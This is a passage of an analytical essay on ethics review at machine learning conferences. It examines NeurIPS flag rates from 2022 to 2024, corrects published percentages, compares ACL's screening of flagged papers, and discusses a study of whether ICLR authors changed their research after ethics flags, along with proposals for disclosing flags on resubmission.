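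The 2026 review form gives a different impression, because a main reviewer who requests an ethics review is indicating that the concern would justify rejecting the paper if substantiated. The two statements are compatible if "punitive" refers to what happens to the authors personally. Penalties for violating the code include barring authors from the conference and reporting them to their employers, and ethics reviewers can do neither.

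The form's standard differs from past practice. Under it, most of the 25 papers with serious issues in the 2022 datasets track should not have gone to ethics reviewers.

The main reason for favoring education is that ethical standards are unsettled. The 2023 guidelines acknowledge that there are no global ethical principles or laws, and state that ethics should "guide, not limit" scientific discovery. In 2022, for example, the chairs decided not to require IRB approval, even though questions about ethical oversight, informed consent and people's ability to withdraw from a dataset came up in both tracks. A strict requirement would have excluded some authors because of where they worked, however well they had treated their participants.

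Disagreement among ethics reviewers is another reason for caution. If two of them disagree on a quarter of papers, a rejection based on one person's opinion could depend heavily on who received the paper. Some concerns also apply to a whole field. One ethics reviewer in Liu and colleagues' sample argued against rejecting a paper that used JFT-300M, a large image dataset, because one set of authors should not have to answer for an established dataset. Harsher treatment could also discourage authors from disclosing risks, which NeurIPS depends on them to do. It tells main reviewers to reward authors for being upfront about negative impacts.

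Some evidence suggests that authors take the advice seriously. In Liu and colleagues' sample, authors replied to 56 of the 96 ethics reviews (58%), and when they addressed suggestions, they were always open to at least some of them. They also defended their work, most often by pointing to its benefits (15 replies), limiting the situations in which it should apply (12) or correcting the ethics reviewer (11).

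However, most of these papers were accepted, and their authors had a good reason to cooperate. Bengio and colleagues counted 452 ethics reviews in total, and authors replied to only 140 of them (31%). Without Liu and colleagues' sample, the reply rate drops to about 24%, and the remaining reviews were mostly of rejected papers. This is a rough estimate, because Liu and colleagues counted a joint reply to several ethics reviews once for each review. The chairs had assigned ethics reviewers even to papers with little chance of acceptance so that all authors could benefit, and those who did not reply may still have learned something.

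Supporters of gatekeeping can argue that advice depends too much on authors' goodwill. Nishi and colleagues point out that major conferences influence which research gains attention and legitimacy, so they share responsibility for what they accept. Discussion also cannot repair every harm. For example, adding a paragraph on limitations does not compensate annotators whom the authors underpaid. However, rejection keeps a paper out of only one conference, and Nishi and colleagues found that ICLR authors often dropped their concessions after their papers were rejected.

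Conditional acceptance seems the most promising compromise, because authors receive specific advice and the chairs can check that they follow it. In 2021, all eight conditionally accepted papers were eventually accepted. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the chairs had already rejected the one paper whose authors they thought could not make the changes in time.

The 2026 form moves ethics review towards gatekeeping, though ethics reviewers still only advise. If main reviewers follow it strictly, ethics reviewers will mostly see papers at risk of rejection. Authors with smaller, fixable problems will then have to rely on guidance from their main reviewers, who may know much less about research ethics.

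## What the published figures show, and whether flags change research

NeurIPS has published its flag rate, the share of submissions flagged for ethics review, for 2022, 2023 and 2024. Luccioni and colleagues published one set of counts for 2022 that autumn, and the 2023 ethics review chairs published another in NeurIPS's 2023 report.

| Year | Main track | Datasets track | All submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
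| 2022, original count | 419 (4.02%) | 81 (18.12%) | 500 (4.60%) |
| 2022, count in the 2023 report | 362 (3.48%) | 112 (25.06%) | 474 (4.37%) |
| 2023 | 395 (3.20%) | 107 (10.96%) | 502 (3.77%) |
| 2024 | not given | not given | 958 (5.48%) |

Luccioni and colleagues gave no submission totals, so the percentages in the first row use the totals from the 2023 report (10,411 main-track and 447 datasets-track papers). The 2024 figures come from that year's NeurIPS fact sheet. The number of flagged papers nearly doubled in 2024, while submissions grew by 31%.

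NeurIPS does not appear to have published a count for 2025. The 2025 NeurIPS fact sheet doesn't include one, and neither do the chairs' two reports on that year's reviewing, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) and *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). If a count does appear, calculating a rate will require a denominator that covers the same tracks. The fact sheet lists 21,575 submissions, but according to the program chairs that is the main track alone, and the datasets track received another 1,995.

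NeurIPS may still publish a count for 2026. None of the seven items in its 8 November newsletter covered ethics review (NeurIPS, 2026), but the conference does not open until 6 December. Outsiders cannot count the flagged papers themselves, because NeurIPS does not label them publicly and lets authors keep their ethics reviews private.

### The two counts for 2022

Whether flags rose or fell in each track depends on which figures are used. In the 2023 report's figures, flags fell from 112 to 107 in the datasets track and rose from 362 to 395 in the main track. In the original figures, they rose from 81 to 107 in the datasets track and fell from 419 to 395 in the main track. Flags per submission fell in both tracks on either count because submissions grew so much.

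The 2023 chairs marked their table as preliminary and did not mention the earlier figures. They may have moved some papers from one track to the other, but that cannot fully explain the differences, because moving 31 papers would account for the datasets track and still leave the main track 26 papers short.

The discrepancy also affects how much of any improvement can be attributed to each track. If both tracks had kept their 2022 flag rates, reviewers would have flagged about 674 papers in 2023, 172 more than they did. The datasets track accounts for 138 of those 172 papers on the 2023 report's count, but only 70 on the original count.

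### Flags by area

The 2023 report breaks down main-track flags by area of concern, but its percentages for 2023 are wrong because the chairs divided that year's counts by 362, the number of papers flagged in 2022, instead of 395. The last column below gives the corrected percentages. A paper can have flags in several areas, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Area | 2022 papers | 2023 papers | 2023 share, as published | 2023 share, corrected |
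|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 47 | 122 | 33.7% | 30.9% |
| Privacy and security | 63 | 91 | 25.1% | 23.0% |
| Inadequate data and algorithm evaluation | 35 | 83 | 22.9% | 21.0% |
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 47 | 76 | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| Research integrity | 56 | 63 | 17.4% | 15.9% |
| Responsible research practice | 30 | 61 | 16.9% | 15.4% |
| Failure to comply with the Code of Ethics | – | 53 | 14.6% | 13.4% |
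| Legal compliance | 17 | 39 | 10.8% | 9.9% |

The chairs reported that reviewers had flagged bias and fairness at "nearly triple the rate" of 2022, and that the rates for legal compliance and responsible research practice had doubled. With the correct denominator, the share for bias and fairness rose about 2.4-fold, from 13.0% to 30.9%.

Much of even that increase comes from a change to the form, which from 2023 required main reviewers to name an area when they flagged a paper. The 2022 column adds up to 295 and the 2023 column to 588, about twice as many, although the number of flagged papers rose by only 9%. The count for an area could therefore double without that area making up a larger share of reviewers' concerns.

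That is roughly what happened with legal compliance, which went from 5.8% to 6.6% of all the areas named, and with responsible research practice, which went from 10.2% to 10.4%. Bias and fairness grew from 16% to 21% on this measure, so reviewers were probably more concerned about it than the year before, but far less than three times as concerned.

### Did the lower rate mean that authors took ethics more seriously?

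The 2023 chairs were "heartened" by the fall in datasets-track flags and believed that the trends showed the research community taking ethics more seriously. The main-track figures are weak evidence for this. On the chairs' own count, the flag rate fell from 3.48% to 3.20%, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if nothing had changed.

The new form could also have caused the fall, by discouraging reviewers from flagging papers when they could not say what was wrong. Excluding the 80 papers that reviewers flagged without an area lowers the 2022 rate to 2.7%, so flags with a stated concern became more common in 2023. The original 2022 count gives the same result, with a rate of 2.9% after removing the 115 papers that had no area. Some of those reviewers would have picked an area if the form had required one, so this does not prove that concern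 increased, but the main track shows no clear sign of improvement.

The chairs have a better case in the datasets track. The flag rate there fell by about 40% on the original 2022 count and by 56% on the later one. The 2022 flags that Luccioni and colleagues counted in that track all had an area, so the fall probably wasn't caused by removing unexplained flags. Authors may well have documented consent and privacy more carefully once they had a code to follow. However, submissions to the track more than doubled in a year, and the additional papers may have covered different subjects. A benchmark of mathematics problems, for example, raises fewer questions about consent than a collection of faces. The number of papers with confirmed problems would be a better test. It was 31 in 2022, but the chairs did not publish a figure for 2023.

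In 2024 the overall flag rate rose to 5.48%, higher than in either earlier year. The rate probably depends both on how often papers have problems and on how readily reviewers flag them, so a community that cares more about ethics might well flag more papers. This is a more likely explanation for the rise than researchers becoming less serious about ethics, which the chairs' reasoning would imply.

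Part of the 2024 rise comes from the growth of the datasets track, which attracts more flags and made up 10.4% of submissions, up from 7.3%. This growth alone would have raised the overall rate to only about 4.0%, so the rate must also have risen in at least one track. If the main track stayed at 3.2%, reviewers flagged about a quarter of the datasets-track papers, as they had in 2022 on the higher count. If the datasets track stayed at 11%, the main-track rate rose to 4.8%. Without a split by track, readers can't tell which is closer to the truth.

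Later evidence on authors' habits is indirect and not very encouraging. In 2025 the datasets track required authors to describe their data in Croissant, a machine-readable format with an extension for recording how they collected the data, what biases it has and whether it is sensitive. NeurIPS reported that few submissions used the extension. It blamed unclear instructions and poor support from hosting platforms, so low uptake doesn't necessarily mean that authors were indifferent.

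### How many flags survive a closer look

A flag rate is also a poor guide to how many papers have real problems. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose annual conference is a main venue for language technology research, screens its flags before ethics reviewers see them. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), reviewers flagged 391 papers that year, and the ethics chairs decided that 75 (19%) needed a full review. The chairs sent comments on minor issues to about ten others. About 20 papers dropped out through early rejection or withdrawal.

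One ethics reviewer and one chair assessed each remaining paper. They reached 56 decisions: they found no issue in one paper, minor issues in 24 and major issues in 27, and recommended rejecting four. By contrast, 50 of the 81 flagged papers in the 2022 NeurIPS datasets track had no apparent issue after ethics review. Screening evidently saves ethics reviewers a lot of work, but the comparison makes ACL's screening look somewhat better than it was, because the chairs who picked the papers also took part in the decisions. It is also not known how many of the papers the chairs set aside had problems that a full review would have found.

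At ACL, authors first get reviews from a shared pool and then choose whether to commit their paper to the conference. They committed 19 of the 24 papers with minor issues, but only seven of those with major issues. ACL accepted three of the seven, based on the authors' replies and the recommendations of senior area chairs. The other papers with major issues may have needed more work, or their authors may have tried another conference, where people might not know about the ethics review.

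The ACL chairs had trouble predicting how many reviewers they would need, and asked for statistics from several conference cycles to make this easier. NeurIPS could help its own future chairs by publishing flags, confirmed issues and outcomes together each year.

### What authors change after a rejection

Nishi and colleagues followed flagged papers to their next venue to see whether the authors had done anything about the concern. They could not do this for NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which release rejected papers only if the authors opt in. ICLR makes all its submissions and reviews public, so they collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and searched the reviews for ticked ethics boxes.

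They found 2,498 flagged papers, with the yearly number rising from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions in 2026 (ICLR, 2026), so about 5.6% were flagged, close to the NeurIPS rate in 2024.

ICLR had rejected 1,857 of the flagged papers, or their authors had withdrawn them. Nishi and colleagues searched an index of scholarly works for later versions, using titles, authors' surnames and terms from the abstracts. They read the 601 best matches by hand and kept 446 that were clearly resubmissions of the same project. They then compared each concern with the relevant parts of both versions:

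| Change related to the ethics concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that they could observe | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as limitations or claims | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent, oversight or access | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or experiments | 5 | 1% |

Authors therefore changed the research itself in only 76 resubmissions (17%). For example, they removed identifying details, added safety evaluations, obtained consent or an IRB review, or restricted access to their data.

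To find out why, Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers and invited their authors to interviews. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length, then left their concessions out of the next version. Some treated the criticism as a dispute about the conventions of their field. Three authors agreed to an interview. One had mostly added tables and metrics, and another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods essentially unchanged. The third had cut the disputed part of the paper and recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation, yet still described the main criticism as one of presentation. Three interviews are too few to represent ICLR authors, and authors with strong feelings about peer review may have been more willing to talk.

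Whether 17% is low depends on how many of the flags deserved a change to the research, which Nishi and colleagues did not assess. If ICLR's flags were unfounded as often as those in the 2022 NeurIPS datasets track, only about 170 of the 446 resubmissions had a real issue to fix, and the 76 changed papers could be as many as 45% of them. The rate of unfounded flags comes from another conference and a different kind of paper, so this estimate only illustrates how much the result could change.

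Changes in wording can also satisfy a reviewer's request. In 2021, NeurIPS ethics reviewers asked for discussion of an issue more often than for steps to reduce the harm, and an author who was asked for a paragraph on misuse could comply by writing one. Counting these cases, 229 resubmissions (51%) responded to the concern in some way. Nishi and colleagues accept that such revisions can improve a paper, but they asked whether flags make research safer, and a new paragraph does little for people whose data the authors collected without consent.

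They acknowledge that their sample also leaves out authors who dropped a project because of a flag. They found resubmissions for only about a quarter of the 1,857 papers. If authors had abandoned even one in ten of the rest for ethical reasons, that would be about 140 projects, nearly twice the number that changed. But the 2026 round produced 44% of all the flags, and its authors had only months to resubmit, so many of the missing papers probably just haven't been resubmitted yet.

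Other gaps could make flags look more effective than they are. Authors may have made some of the 76 changes for unrelated reasons, and there is no comparison with unflagged papers to show how often researchers add a safety evaluation anyway. Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they give no figure for how often they agreed.

Nishi and colleagues expect the same pattern at other conferences, though perhaps not to the same extent. NeurIPS assigns flagged papers to ethics reviewers who suggest specific remedies, which might persuade more authors than a ticked box and a complaint from one main reviewer. But authors whom NeurIPS rejects have the same incentive to move on. The study excludes accepted papers, whose authors may still face conditions or requests before publication. It is therefore good evidence that a flag on a rejected paper seldom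 leads to a visible change in the research, but much weaker evidence about ethics review as a whole.

### Should flags follow a paper to its next conference?

Nishi and colleagues' main recommendation is that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit. Authors would name the kind of concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the flag. The new conference could then ask an independent ethics reviewer to look at the concern. Main reviewers and area chairs would not learn the earlier venue, scores or reviews, and the first conference's opinion would not bind the second.

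The 2021 NeurIPS experiment strongly supports this. When one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it only about 13% of the time, so most authors who ignore a flag can expect the next committee to miss the problem.

But the same figure should also make conferences wary of passing on every flag. Authors would have to explain a reviewer's mistaken flag each time they resubmitted the paper. The workload could also be considerable. If the usual three-quarters of ICLR's flagged papers were rejected or withdrawn in 2026, about 800 flagged papers needed a new venue. NeurIPS handled 958 flagged papers in all of 2024. Authors might also not disclose a flag, and a conference could check this against ICLR's public reviews but not against the private ones at NeurIPS.

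A more practical rule would require disclosure only when an ethics reviewer had confirmed the concern. Authors would know whether this had happened, because NeurIPS already shows them their ethics reviews. They would not have to disclose most unfounded flags, and a serious finding would still not be lost when a paper was rejected.

Nishi and colleagues also want conferences to review ethics before authors submit the full paper, while they can still change how they collect data or design experiments. Researchers in computer security have made similar proposals. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* describes two of them, registering studies in advance and setting up shared review boards for early advice. Early review would address the basic weakness of the present system, which is that reviewers learn about problems such as underpaid annotators long after they happen.

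It would also need many reviewers at a conference with more than 20,000 submissions, and a compulsory form can easily become a formality. When the security conference USENIX Security made ethics sections mandatory for 2025, it rejected over 20% of papers in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. Some researchers interviewed for the same study warned that too many rules would lead authors to use language models to write their ethics sections. An early review limited to projects that collect data about people, or that plan to release a risky model, would be easier to staff, and authors would be less likely to treat it as paperwork.
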